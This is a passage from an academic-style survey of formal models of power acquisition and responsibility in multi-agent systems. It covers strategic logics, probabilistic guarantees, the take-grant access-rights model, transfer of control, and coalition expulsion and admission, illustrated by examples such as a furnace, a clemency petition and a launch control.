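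The campaign example does not justify the measure here, because an investor needs to know the costs and chances. Yazdanpanah and Dastani say that they look at the best case because their degrees reflect the maximum power a group can expect to have, and that assessing legal culpability would call for the minimum. This justifies choosing the shortest sequence over the longest, but not treating an improbable sequence like a probable one.

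They planned to extend their measures to models with probabilities. Later work has used probability to study responsibility, but not to define an acquisition distance. Mu and Najib compute how much each agent contributed to the probability of an outcome, given what the agents chose to do. In their example of two cars at a snowy junction, the cars are certain to crash if neither brakes.

To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib start from the case in which both cars brake, then switch them to driving on one at a time. Car 1 raises the probability of a crash by 0.48 if it switches first, from 0.12 to 0.6, and by 0.8 if it switches second, from 0.2 to 1. Its share is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 a share of 0.24, and the two shares add up to the whole increase of 0.88. Car 1 has the larger share because its brakes are more likely to work.

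This divides responsibility for choices already made, whereas the functional degree concerns power a group might have in future. Gladyshev and colleagues, including Dastani, combine probability, strategic power and time in one logic, and prove that a computer can efficiently check whether a statement in that logic holds in a given model.

#### Sequences made of other people's actions

A power acquisition sequence consists of full joint actions, and the coalition's own part in them may be trivial. In the launch example, a takes both steps that matter, while b and c only wait. In the war example, congress takes the only step, and the president waits. Yazdanpanah and Dastani acknowledge as a limitation that a coalition may have a power acquisition sequence but no strategy of its own for reaching the state in which it could block.

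This may not matter much for the campaign, which can prepare for a situation in which the president has the last word, whoever brings it about. The campaign certainly should not try to bring it about itself. The president gains power over the war only if congress approves it, which requires D and at least one of the other two parties to vote in favour, so following the president's power acquisition sequence as a plan would bring war closer.

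The degree of b and c in q0 is 1/3 when they have to wait for a to give the control away. It would also be 1/3 if they could complete the transfer themselves in two steps unless a launched first. The degree therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what b and c can achieve.

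## When outsiders do not help: strategies in place of joint plans

A power acquisition sequence works as a plan only if every agent follows it. To find out what b and c can do if a refuses to hand over control, we have to replace the fixed series of moves with a strategy, which specifies what each coalition member does in every state the system might reach.

Three questions then come apart:

- Can all the agents together bring the coalition to power? The functional degree of Yazdanpanah and Dastani answers only this question.
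- Can the coalition get there with the help of certain outsiders, whatever the remaining agents do?
- Can the coalition get there alone, whatever any outsider does?

The war vote shows the difference. All the parties together can give the president the last word by approving the war. D and R can do this even if G votes against it, and D and G can do it even if R votes against it, but D's votes alone are not enough. The president cannot get the war approved alone.

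All three questions have the same form: does a coalition C, together with a set of helpers H, have a strategy that, whatever everyone else does, leads to a state in which C can block S? H may contain every outsider, some of them or nobody. Adding members never removes a group's ability to enforce something, so extra helpers can shorten the route to such a state but not lengthen it. If C needs no helpers, it can guarantee that it acquires the power.

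### Searching backwards against resistance

The backward search for the shortest sequence needs only one change. It used to add a state if some full joint action led from there to a state already marked. Now the group must be able to force the system into a marked state:

1. Mark every state in which C can block S, even if C has members to spare.
2. Look for unmarked states in which C and its helpers have a joint action that leads to a marked state whatever the others do. Mark all of these at the end of the round.
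3. Repeat the second step until a round adds nothing.

Let W₀ be the set of states in which C can block S, and let pre(W) be the set of states from which C and its helpers can enforce W. Each round computes Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ pre(Wᵢ). The final set is a fixed point because another round would leave it unchanged.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of computation and points out that it finishes within as many rounds as there are states. If a state is marked in round n, the group can guarantee success from that state within n steps. The marks also determine the group's strategy, which is to play a joint action in each state that leads to states marked earlier. The group does not need to remember how it reached its current state.

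For b and c in the launch example, the search runs as follows.

| Round | States marked with a's help | States marked without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q2 | q2 |
| 1 | q1 | none |
| 2 | q0 | search already over |

In q1, b and c can only wait, while a may launch or hold instead of completing the transfer. So b and c cannot force the system into q2, and the search stops without finding a route for them on their own. If a helps, their distance from q0 is 2.

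The result is the same in a version where b and c can carry out the transfer themselves in two steps unless a launches first, because a could still launch in q1. But b and c now need a only to do nothing, rather than to act as in the original. Deleting "launch" from a's options and searching again for b and c alone distinguishes the two cases. The search then marks q1 and q0 in the new version. In the original it still marks only q2, because a can hold forever.

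### Why power gained unaided is not new

Suppose b and c had a route of their own, meaning that whatever a did, they could bring the system, without a launch on the way, to a state from which they could prevent the launch for good. Then they could already prevent it for good from the start, by following the route and then refusing every time. They would have been weak in the sense that they had work to do first, but not powerless in the long run.

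The argument also works one step at a time, and it rests on a law given by Newman and colleagues. A coalition can reach a goal through permitted states exactly when it is already at the goal, or when it is in a permitted state and can force the next state to be one from which it can still reach the goal. Here the permitted states are those outside S, and the goal is a state outside S in which the coalition can block S. A coalition that can reach this goal but is not yet there must be able to force the next state to lie outside S, which is what blocking S means. So the coalition could block S at the start of the route and at every point along it. A search that admits only states outside S therefore marks only the states it started with.

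Power that is new over the long run must come from another source. Agent a may help b and c by handing over the control. It may be indifferent and let them take the control when it could have launched. It may try to launch but press the wrong button. Or the launcher may jam by chance.

The converse does not hold, since power gained through other people's actions need not be new over the long run. For example, the president's veto over the war is not new in this sense, because the president could plan from the start to use it.

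#### Where the argument is weaker than it looks

The argument assumes that every outsider who could stop the coalition would do so. If b and c can take the control in two steps unless a launches, they count as powerless in q0, however unlikely a is to launch. On this account, much of what people would ordinarily call seizing power is taking power that others allowed someone to take. This usage is defensible, but it means that "indifference" covers many cases, including those where outsiders notice what is happening too late to resist.

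The effort that prevention takes is also missing. A movement might be able to win a veto through ten years of campaigning that nobody can stop. If the outcome cannot happen in the meantime, the movement could already prevent it before the campaign began. Winning the veto doesn't change that ability, but it reduces the work still needed from ten years of campaigning to one vote.

The model also fixes in advance which actions each agent can take in each state. Suppose b and c invent a device that disables the launcher. If they were certain to succeed, building it was an option from the beginning, so their power was not new, and a model that left out that option was wrong about their power. The argument also assumes that agents know the whole model. A coalition that lacks some of this information may be unable to use a route that exists.

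Finally, the argument requires that S does not occur while the coalition is gaining the power to block it. Suppose launches can happen repeatedly, and b and c can storm the control room in one step whatever a does, but a can launch during that step. Then b and c cannot block the next launch, but after storming the room they can block every later one. They gain this power without outside help. They already had some long-run power at the start, because they could guarantee at most one launch. The argument therefore holds if the outcome to be blocked is a second launch, but not if it is the next launch.

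### Distant responsibility and the furnace

"Distant responsibility", a formal notion from 2016, again treats responsibility as the ability to prevent an outcome, but uses strategies instead of power acquisition sequences. A group is distantly responsible for S in d steps if it is a minimal group with a strategy that takes the system out of S in d steps, whatever the outsiders do, and has no strategy that does so in fewer steps.

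The definition is illustrated by a furnace with three workers. In each step, every worker adds a unit of fuel, makes a spark or rests. A cold furnace holds up to three units, and any excess goes back to the bunker. Once the furnace is full, a spark in a later step lights it. To keep it burning, at least two workers must add fuel in every step. Otherwise it burns up its remaining fuel and goes out. The outcome S is that the furnace is out, so S already holds at the start, when the furnace is cold and empty.

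One worker needs three steps to load the furnace and a fourth to light it. Two workers can load it in two steps and light it in the third, and three workers can load and light it in two steps. The backward search from a burning furnace gives the same step counts.

| Cold furnace | Steps for one worker | Steps for two | Steps for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units of fuel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 units | 2 | 2 | 2 |
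| 1 unit | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| empty | 4 | 3 | 2 |

These figures are the number of steps until the furnace burns. Blocking power comes one step earlier, because a worker standing at a loaded furnace can end the outage in the next step.

A worker thus acquires blocking power without help. When the furnace is empty, the worker cannot have it burning in the next step, but can load it and then light it. This does not contradict the argument about unaided power, because S holds at every step along the way. The worker could also guarantee from the outset that the furnace would burn at some point in the next four steps.

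#### Lighting it and keeping it lit

The 2016 definitions distinguish achieving something from maintaining it. A group achieves a burning furnace if it can get the furnace lit, and maintains one if it can also keep the furnace burning from then on.

A second search finds the states in which a group can maintain its success. It starts with all the states outside S and repeatedly removes every state from which the group cannot force the next state to be one of those that remain, until there are none left to remove. For a single worker, the state with the burning furnace is removed immediately, because the other two can rest. For two workers it stays, since they can both add fuel in every step. One worker can therefore light the furnace but not keep it lit. Two workers can light it within three steps and all three can light it within two, and either group can then keep it lit. In the launch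 example, the same search leaves only q2 for b and c, who can refuse there forever.

A manager who wants a fire in two steps needs all three workers, but a manager who can wait four steps needs only one. If the furnace has to stay lit, the manager needs at least two workers, however long the wait. The 2016 proposal is meant for decisions of this kind, but it leaves the cost function for weighing a smaller group against a faster one to future work.

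#### Outsiders who help too much

The definition as written does not produce the figure of four steps for a single worker. It requires the furnace to be burning at step d exactly, and the other two workers can prevent that. If they might rest throughout, the only plan that works in four steps is to add fuel three times and then make a spark. But suppose they join in:

- In the first step, all three add fuel, and the furnace is full.
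- In the second, one of the other two makes a spark, and the furnace lights.
- In the third, both of them rest, and it goes out with no fuel left.
- After the fourth, it cannot be burning, because an empty furnace needs at least two steps.

The lone worker cannot stop any of this. Aiming for a different step does not help, because the other two can adjust the timing of the fire. So under the printed definition, no single worker is responsible for the cold, empty furnace in any number of steps, although the text lists all three as responsible in four. The figures for two and three workers are still correct, because these groups can keep the furnace burning once it is lit.

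Replacing "in exactly d steps" with "within d steps" repairs the definition. A lone worker then adds fuel whenever the cold furnace holds fewer than three units and makes a spark when it holds three. The others can speed this up but cannot slow it down. The backward search uses this definition, so it gives four.

A second example in the 2016 text has a similar fault. The goal is a furnace that is either burning or cold with exactly two units of fuel. The text says that any two workers can achieve this from an empty furnace in one step, but if both add fuel, the third worker can prevent it by adding a third unit. The example was meant to show that a minimal group for maintaining something need not be a minimal group for achieving it. This is true, and a cold furnace with three units of fuel shows it, since one worker can light it in the next step but it takes two to keep it lit. Both faulty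 examples fail because outsiders can thwart a group by doing more of what it is doing.

To avoid the paradox that the empty group "blocks" anything that cannot happen, the 2016 paper assigns responsibility within d steps only if all agents together can leave S in that time and the empty group cannot. This removes the paradox, but it also means that nobody is responsible for the war in the congress example, however many steps are allowed. No vote in congress leads straight to war, so the empty group can achieve "no war" in one step.

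### Who moves last

Outsiders often help by moving first. Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, describes a prisoner's petition for clemency in Montana in 2014. A board could deny the petition or recommend it to the governor, who could then grant or refuse it. At the start, neither the board nor the governor can alone block the outcome in which the prisoner stays in prison, though they can do so together. Once the board has recommended clemency, the governor can block that outcome alone, but there is no point at which the board can.

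If the governor instead decides first and the board second, the board can free the prisoner alone once the governor has agreed, while the governor never can. Clemency requires both to agree in either order, but only the one who decides last can gain the power to grant it alone. As the argument about unaided power implies, that power depends on an outsider. When the board decides first, for example, the governor cannot make it recommend clemency.

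Release is different because either side can prevent it, whichever goes first. In the Montana procedure, the board can deny the petition, and the governor can plan to refuse if the board recommends release.

Shi uses the same backward search for systems in which agents take turns, working back from the final outcomes to compute what an agent can guarantee. One good option is enough when it is the agent's turn, but every option must be good for the agent when it is someone else's.

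*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives another case, in which two factories on a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same moment, neither can save the fish alone. If factory B decides second and knows what A did, B can save the fish alone once A has held back its pollutant. Suppose a third factory, C, also has 20 kg and decides last. C can then save the fish alone only if both A and B have held back. If A has held back, B can no longer save the fish alone, but by holding back too it can make sure that C will be able to.

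Jiang and Naumov point out that people sometimes introduce an order of decisions for this reason. Give-way signs determine which driver decides last, so that a particular driver can prevent a collision and is responsible for it if one happens.

The order of moves can matter in two ways. At the river and in the clemency case, it determines who gains power along the way, but not what anyone can force at the start. In the coin game, it also changes what players can force at the start, because a player who will see the other coin before choosing can guarantee a mismatch.

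Newman and colleagues explain when each case arises. They attach an order of moves to every statement about what a coalition can force. Once the order is fixed, either the coalition can force a given result or the other agents can prevent it. If this was already true when everyone moved at once, imposing an order changes nothing at the start. It was true of the factories and clemency, but not of the coins.

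They also prove that a coalition loses nothing if its members see more of the outsiders' moves before making their own. The order of moves matters only because it determines which outsiders' moves each member sees before choosing. The order among the members, or among outsiders who move one after another, makes no difference.

### When chance plays a part

A coalition with no certain route to power may still have a good chance of getting there. Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL) can express this. Its basic formula, as *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) explains it, states that a coalition has a strategy to enforce something with at least a given probability. Mu and Najib use a version that also limits the number of steps. In their notation, guaranteed acquisition becomes

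⟨C⟩P≥p [¬S U≤k B],

where B stands for "C can block S". The formula is true if C has a strategy that, with probability at least p, takes it to blocking power within k steps and without S occurring first.

Suppose that b and c can take over the control in two steps unless a launches first, and that the launcher jams in 30 per cent of attempts. If a tries to launch in both steps, b and c succeed only if the launcher jams twice, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They therefore have at least a 9 per cent chance whatever a does. If the launcher jams on the first attempt, their chance rises to 30 per cent, and if it jams again, they can block every later launch.

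They owe the rise from 9 to 30 per cent to luck. After the first attempt there is a 30 per cent chance that they are in the better position and a 70 per cent chance that the launch has happened, so on average their chance of preventing the launch is still 0.3 × 30 = 9 per cent. If outsiders resist as well as they can, a coalition cannot, on average, raise its guaranteed chance of preventing S. But if a does not try to launch in the first step, b and c move from 9 to 30 per cent without luck. This extends the argument about unaided power to cases that involve chance.

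If no available action is entirely safe, "blocking" has to mean keeping the risk below some limit, as with the cars at the snowy junction. Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of an AI adviser choosing a treatment for a patient who has a 60 per cent risk of dying if untreated. Treatment A lowers the risk to 55 per cent, B to 30 and C to 10. The adviser can keep the risk below 20 per cent by choosing C, but cannot keep it below 5 per cent. The choice of limit therefore determines which states the backward search starts from.

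Gladyshev and colleagues doubt that a fixed limit is always appropriate, because laws against endangering others do not usually specify one. They formulate two alternatives. Under the first, a group is responsible if it could have made the risk lower, and under the second, if it raised the risk above its earlier level. An adviser who picks B is responsible under the first but not the second. The first test seems too strict for a car on a motorway. The car could remove the risk of an accident by stopping in a car park, so it would fail the test merely by keeping to its present speed.

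These judgements concern a choice already made, but they depend on what the group could have enforced. Gladyshev and colleagues contrast this with a PATL-based measure of whether one agent could have avoided the outcome with the other agents' actions held fixed. By that measure, either coin player could have avoided a match, although neither could have guaranteed a mismatch.

Their own logic can describe any fixed number of steps by nesting one statement inside another, but it cannot express that something was possible at some unspecified earlier time. They expect that adding PATL's operators would make the logic more expressive, though they think it would be extremely difficult to find a complete set of axioms for the result.

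### What the search costs

Without chance or hidden information, the search takes little computation relative to the size of the model. Newman and colleagues report that checking whether a formula of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) holds in a given state is "PTIME-complete". The time needed grows no faster than a power of the model's size, and the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within such a limit.

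As in the search for the shortest sequence, the difficulty is that each new agent multiplies the number of full joint actions. The furnace has three workers with three actions each, so a complete table of its transitions needs 3³ = 27 rows per state. With 20 workers, it would need 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. Jiang and Naumov make the same point about agents who decide in turn. The time Shi's method takes grows as a power of the number of final outcomes, but that number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

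A rule such as "add up the units, to a maximum of three" takes one line however many workers there are. But the search can still be long, because the program may have to try each joint action of the coalition against each possible reply. Newman and colleagues prove that checking a compactly described model is "PSPACE-complete" for their logic with an order of moves. This means a computer can do the check with a moderate amount of memory, but nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

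The work is easier when agents are interchangeable. For the furnace workers, it is enough to count how many add fuel, make a spark or rest, which gives only 231 combinations for 20 workers. The same shortcut works for a committee whose members have equal votes, but it may not work for a group of agents with different powers.

Looking for helpers adds to the computation. A coalition facing 20 outsiders has more than a million possible sets of helpers. The search doesn't have to test them all, because once a set is sufficient, every larger set that contains it is too.

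*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a PATL formula holds if agents see only part of the state and may remember everything they have seen. The paper therefore works with strategies that use limited memory.

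## Actions that transfer or redistribute control

In the launch example, a can hand over control only because the modeller wrote a handover into the table of states. Other models give general rules for who may pass what to whom, which let us work out every redistribution possible from a given starting point. Logicians have developed such models for delegation, computer scientists for access rights, and economists for bodies that decide on their own membership.

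### Giving away a variable

*Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014) describes the world by a fixed list of variables, each either true or false. Exactly one agent controls each variable and can set it to either value. A coalition controls all the variables its members control.

An agent i can also give control of a variable p to an agent j, written i ⇝ₚ j. Only the agent who controls p can do this, and the transfer doesn't change p's value. If j gives p straight back, the original situation is restored. Longer programs can combine transfers, as in "i keeps giving variables to j until j can achieve the goal". The number of possible distributions of control is finite but grows quickly. Four agents and eight variables allow 4⁸, or 65,536.

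In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 controls p and q, which are both true, and agent 2 controls r, which is false. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that if agent 1 gives either p or q to agent 2, then agent 2 can make "(p or q) and r" true. Agent 2 could also do this before the transfer, because the paper's basic notion of ability holds the other agents' variables fixed. Since p and q are already true, agent 2 only has to make r true.

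Before the transfer, agent 1 could block agent 2's goal by making both p and q false. Afterwards, agent 2 controls one of them and can guarantee the goal by keeping that variable true, whatever agent 1 does. The logic can express this stronger claim only by combining two operators, which together say that agent 2 has a setting of its own variables that makes the goal hold for every setting of the others' variables.

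The same model can represent a shared veto. Suppose the outcome to be blocked is "p or q is true", and agent 1 gives p to agent 2 and then q to agent 3. The minimal blocking coalition is {1} at first, {1, 2} after the first transfer and {2, 3} after the second. Only one agent controls each variable at a time, so agents can share a veto only if the outcome depends on several variables.

Van der Hoek and colleagues call the power to set variables first-order control and the power to transfer them second-order control. Setting a variable never changes who controls what. A coalition can achieve a goal that concerns only the values of variables exactly when its members could give all their variables to one member, who could then achieve it alone. Transfers inside a coalition therefore never extend what its members can do together, though they can let one member do it without the rest. The coalition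 as a whole gains power only when an outsider gives one of its members control of a variable.

#### A swap with a gap in the middle

Another example has a server and two clients. The server takes turns with client 1 controlling p₁ and with client 2 controlling p₂. The server always holds one of the two variables, so it can guarantee that they are never both true. One of the clients holds the other variable and can guarantee that at least one is true. In a swap, the server gives its variable to one client and receives the other variable from the other client. According to the paper, this division of power stays the same after any number of swaps.

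After every completed swap, the server can still prevent both variables from being true, but it loses this power partway through the swap. It gives its variable away before it receives the other one, so for one step the clients hold both. They could then make both true, or the second client could keep its variable instead of handing it over. The logic does not capture this because it treats the swap as a single program and describes only what holds once the program has finished. Reversing the order would protect the server, but the clients would then hold neither variable for one step.

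Checking whether a statement in this logic holds is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can do it with moderate memory but may not be able to do it quickly. *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues, 2014) confirmed this result but found the original proof inadequate. The original algorithm guesses a series of transfers and reverses the answer wherever the statement contains a "not". This turns "some guess succeeds" into "every guess fails", which the proof had not allowed for. The 2014 paper gives an algorithm that avoids guessing. To check whether a long series of steps leads from one situation to another, it tries every possible halfway point and checks the two halves separately. This saves memory because the algorithm can discard each halfway point after testing it.

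### Granting and revoking power by decree

A new rule can take power from an agent without that agent's consent and give it to another. In *Dynamic Coalition Logic*, Galimullin and Ågotnes describe a company whose board of Alice, Bob and Carol decides by majority. After Bob makes suspicious transactions, a new entry in the company's smart contract removes his right to vote and gives Ellen one.

The logic covers a simpler kind of change, in which one agent gains or loses the power to determine the next state on its own. A grant of this power specifies a condition, an agent and a goal. In every state where the condition holds, the agent gains a new action for each state that satisfies the goal, and that action leads to that state whatever the other agents do.

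They illustrate this with a host and a guest who may or may not have coffee. There are three states: neither has coffee, only the host does, or both do. When neither has coffee, the host chooses the next state by pouring no cups, one or two, while the guest can only wait. A grant then allows the guest, when without coffee, to force a state in which the guest has some. The only such state is the one where both have coffee, so the guest gains an action that leads to it from each of the other two.

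The host loses power as a result, although the grant does not mention the host. Before the grant, the host could keep the guest from having coffee by not pouring any. Afterwards, the host can force only one state from the starting point, the one in which both have coffee, because the guest can override the other two choices. Any new power to force an outcome removes everyone else's power to block it.

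For the same reason, a single update may not give such powers to two agents in the same state. Two successive updates can, but the later one overrides the earlier one. If a second update allowed the host to force "neither has coffee", the host's new action would override the guest's, and the power granted earlier to the guest would no longer guarantee anything.

A revocation lists the powers to keep and deletes every other action by which one agent alone determines the next state. It is not allowed if it would leave some agent with no actions. It does not delete an action that only narrows the next state to two possibilities, even if a regulator objects to both. Galimullin and Ågotnes also leave open how to give a coalition a power that none of its members has alone, which a shared veto requires.

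### Can a right ever reach a given person?

A similar question arises about access rights in computer systems. If users can pass rights to one another, a list of who may read a file today is a poor guide to who may read it next week. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman stated the problem in general form in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They describe a system by a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (anything that rights can apply to). Each cell lists the subject's rights over that object. A command checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

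The safety question is whether a subject can obtain a given right through a series of permitted commands. It has the same form as the question of whether a power acquisition sequence exists, with an access right in place of blocking power. But no algorithm can answer the safety question for every set of commands.

To prove this, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman show that commands can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right the subject has over itself. Other rights record which square comes next, where the machine is on its tape and what it is about to do. Each step of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. A final command grants the right in question if the machine halts. Someone can therefore obtain that right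 if and only if the machine halts, and Turing had proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it halts.

The proof depends on being able to create new subjects. If the subjects and objects are fixed, only finitely many tables are possible, so a search through them must end, though it may take a very long time. The backward searches for blocking power likewise always finish because their models have finitely many states.

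#### The take-grant model

The result does not rule out a quick answer for a particular set of commands, and the take-grant model has one. It represents a system as a graph whose points are subjects and passive objects, with arrows for the rights that one has over another. Two special rights, "take" and "grant", govern how all the others spread. There are four commands:

- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can copy any right that y has.
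- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y a copy of any right that x has.
- Create: x can make a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights of its own.

Suppose an archivist has the right to read a file, a manager has the take right over the archivist, and a clerk wants to read the file. The link between the clerk and the manager determines whether the clerk can get the read right and who has to help.

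| Link between clerk and manager | Commands in the route | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk can take from the manager | 2 | the clerk |
| The manager can grant to the clerk | 2 | the manager |
| The manager can take from the clerk | 5 | both |
| The clerk can grant to the manager | 5 | both |

In the first case, the clerk takes the manager's right to take from the archivist, then takes the right to read. In the second, the manager takes the right to read and grants it to the clerk. The third case is less obvious, because the arrow points the wrong way:

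1. The manager takes the right to read from the archivist.
2. The clerk creates an empty folder, with take and grant rights over it.
3. The manager takes the clerk's grant right over the folder.
4. The manager grants the folder the right to read the file.
5. The clerk takes that right from the folder.

The fourth case also uses a folder, but here the clerk grants the manager the right to fill it. So if two subjects are willing to cooperate, the direction of the arrow between them does not matter. When every point in the graph is a subject, x can obtain a right if and only if a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing either way, connects x to someone who has it. Lipton and Snyder showed in 1977 that a computer can decide this in time proportional to the size of the graph. Passive objects make the test more complicated. They cannot create folders or take any other action, so arrows that run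 through them must point the right way.

#### How many people have to cooperate

The chain test assumes that everyone along the chain will help. Snyder's 1981 paper *Theft and conspiracy in the Take-Grant protection model* works out the minimum number of subjects that must act. The method first finds what each subject can reach alone, by taking along a chain of take rights and sometimes granting at the end of it. It then draws a line between two subjects if they can pass a right between them without a third subject, either because one can reach the other or because one can put rights into an object from which the other can take them.

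The right has to travel along these lines from someone who can pick it up (the holder, or anyone who can take from the holder) to someone who can deliver it (the recipient, or anyone who can grant to the recipient). The smallest number of subjects who must act is the number on the shortest such path, counting both ends. In the third row of the table, the manager can pick up the right and has a line to the clerk, so two people are enough. The archivist does nothing. Snyder calls it theft when someone gets a right without any of its original holders granting it.

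The acquisition distance measures only the number of steps, which can differ greatly from the number of people who must act. Suppose each of ten people can take rights from the next, and the last may read a file. The first person can get the right to read it alone, in nine takes. But if each person can only take from a mailbox that the next person fills, all ten have to act. The number of people who must be willing to act is probably more informative about how likely a leak is than the number of steps. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives a similar count for sharing information and uses it to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft on a network.

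Taking and granting copy a right, whereas van der Hoek and colleagues' transfers move it. Copying can therefore make an outcome harder to block. If the archivist's right were to delete the file, and the manager and the clerk both obtained copies of that right, the file would survive only if all three refrained from deleting it. The smallest coalition that can block deletion grows with each new holder and shrinks only if a holder gives up the right.

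### Bodies that remove their own members

None of these models includes the agents' preferences. Those preferences matter when members of a body can expel one another, because a member who helps expel someone today may be expelled next. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) list palace coups and the breakdown of a regime's supporting coalition among the internal dangers the regime faces. *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), which they wrote with Daron Acemoglu, models how such a coalition becomes stable.

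Each member of the body has a fixed amount of power. A group of members can expel everyone else if it holds more than half of the body's total power. Those expelled lose all their power and never return, and the remaining members can repeat the procedure. Members want above all to stay in, and then to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible. They cannot make binding promises not to expel one another later.

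If four members have powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, expelling anyone requires more than 11 of the total 22, so not even the strongest member can do it alone. Several groups are strong enough to expel the rest, but they would fare very differently afterwards.

| Group that expels the rest | Its power | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with one other member | 13, 14 or 15 | 10 has more than half and expels the partner |
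| 10 with two other members | 17, 18 or 19 | 10 has more than half and expels both |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | no further expulsion |

Nobody should therefore join 10 in expelling anyone, because 10 would then have a majority alone. That leaves the group of 3, 4 and 5. Its total is 12, so a further expulsion requires more than 6, which every pair has:

- If 3 and 4 expelled 5, then 4 would have more than half of the remaining 7 and could expel 3. So 3 refuses.
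- If 3 and 5 expelled 4, then 5 would have more than half of the remaining 8 and could expel 3. So 3 refuses again.
- If 4 and 5 expelled 3, then 5 would have more than half of the remaining 9 and could expel 4. So 4 refuses.

None of the three members has more than 6, half of their combined 12, so the three stay together. Knowing this, they can safely expel the member with 10, and they gain by doing so. The share of the member with 3 rises from 3/22 to 3/12, or from about 14 to 25 per cent, and the other two shares grow in the same proportion.

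A group is stable if no smaller stable group within it has more than half of the whole group's power. A single member is always stable, and a pair is stable only if its members are equally strong. One can then test groups of three, then four, and so on. In the example, the full body of four is unstable because it contains the stable majority of 3, 4 and 5.

Small differences in power can decide who is expelled. If the three had powers 3, 3 and 4, the two weaker members could expel the strongest, since they would have 6 of the 10 units and neither could then expel the other. A member can also be expelled for being too strong. A newcomer with power 10 who joined members with 3, 4 and 5 would be expelled, but one with power 2 would stay. With the weaker newcomer, the members with 2, 3 and 4 have 9 of the 14 units. Their group is stable because expelling any one of them would leave two unequal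 members, and the stronger could then expel the weaker. Each of the three has a larger share in this group than in any other stable majority, so they expel the member with 5.

An expulsion can also give a coalition the power to block other decisions. Suppose the original body takes ordinary decisions by the same majority of power. At first, no two of the members with 3, 4 and 5 units can block a decision, because the other two members have at least 13 of the 22 units. After the member with 10 units is expelled, any two can, because the third has at most 5 of the remaining 12. Each pair can therefore gain blocking power through a single expulsion, but it needs the third member's help to carry it out.

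### Members who vote on new members

Admitting someone also transfers control if new members get a vote. In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (1998) study a society that exists for a fixed number of periods and holds an election at the start of each. Every member may vote for as many candidates as they like, and a single vote is enough to admit a candidate. Members never resign and cannot be expelled. In the simplest version, a member gains 1 for every period spent with a friend and loses slightly more than 1 for every period spent with an enemy.

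Members would vote for all their friends if there were only one period, but with more periods they also have to consider how those friends will vote. Suppose Ada is the only founder and the society lasts two periods. Ada likes Ben, but Ben likes two other candidates whom Ada regards as enemies. If Ada admits Ben in the first election, she gains 1 in that period. Ben then admits his two friends, and in the second period Ada gains 1 from Ben but loses slightly more than 2 from his friends, so her total is slightly below zero. If she waits until the second election to admit Ben, he joins too late to vote, and her total is 1.

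One member's vote is enough to admit a candidate, so a candidate stays out only if every member withholds their vote. The minimal blocking coalition is therefore the whole membership, and it grows with every admission. Ada alone can keep Ben's friends out as long as Ben is not a member. By postponing his election, she keeps that power until no elections are left.

Barberà and colleagues also find that members may benefit from voting for an enemy. In their model, each member can admit friends without the enemy's help, so the advantage must come from how the enemy's presence changes later elections. *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999) studies clubs that decide by majority, with the European Union, NATO and trade unions as examples, and finds that a stable voting outcome exists under plausible conditions.

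### Steps, consent and reversal

The models of delegation, access rights and membership differ most in who must agree to a step, so a group seeking blocking power has to persuade different people in each model.

| Model | One step | Who must agree | Can it be undone? | What stops further steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of variables | one variable changes hands | the giver | if the recipient gives it back | the holders' unwillingness |
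| Grants by decree | a new rule changes what an agent can force | no agent in the model | partly, by a later rule | rules that clash or leave an agent no action |
| Take-grant | someone obtains a copy of a right | whoever takes or grants | if the recipient gives it up | a lack of take and grant links |
| Expulsion | a group expels the rest | members with over half the power | no | fear of the next expulsion |
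| Admission by one vote | a candidate becomes a member | any one member | no | the end of the last period |

The delegation models do not require the recipient's agreement. Under van der Hoek and colleagues' rules, an agent can give another agent control of a variable that the recipient does not want, and with it a share of the power to block whatever that variable affects. If "responsible" simply means "able to block", an agent can make others responsible without asking them.

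An agent who takes one of these steps usually cannot undo it alone. An agent who gives away control of a variable gets it back only if the new holder agrees, and an agent who grants a copy of a right cannot withdraw it. Ada cannot reverse Ben's admission even if both of them want to. A coalition that relies on getting its power back should therefore consider what the recipient will want after the transfer, which an earlier promise may not determine.

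Only the models of expulsion and admission include what people want, which affects which sequences matter. In the body with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, the safety question could be whether the member with 4 can ever rule alone through a series of permitted expulsions. That member can. The three weaker members expel the member with 10, then the members with 3 and 4 expel the member with 5, and finally the member with 4 expels the member with 3. Every step has the required majority, but the second needs the vote of the member with 3, who can foresee being expelled next and so has reason to vote against it.

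## Power indices and each member's share

An agent's weight can be a poor guide to its influence. Among the members with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, the other three expel the strongest. In the congress vote, the Republicans (R) have three votes and the Greens (G) have two, but either party can pass the bill with the Democrats (D), and neither can block it without the other. Game theorists measure influence with power indices, which count how often a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

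### Four ways of counting

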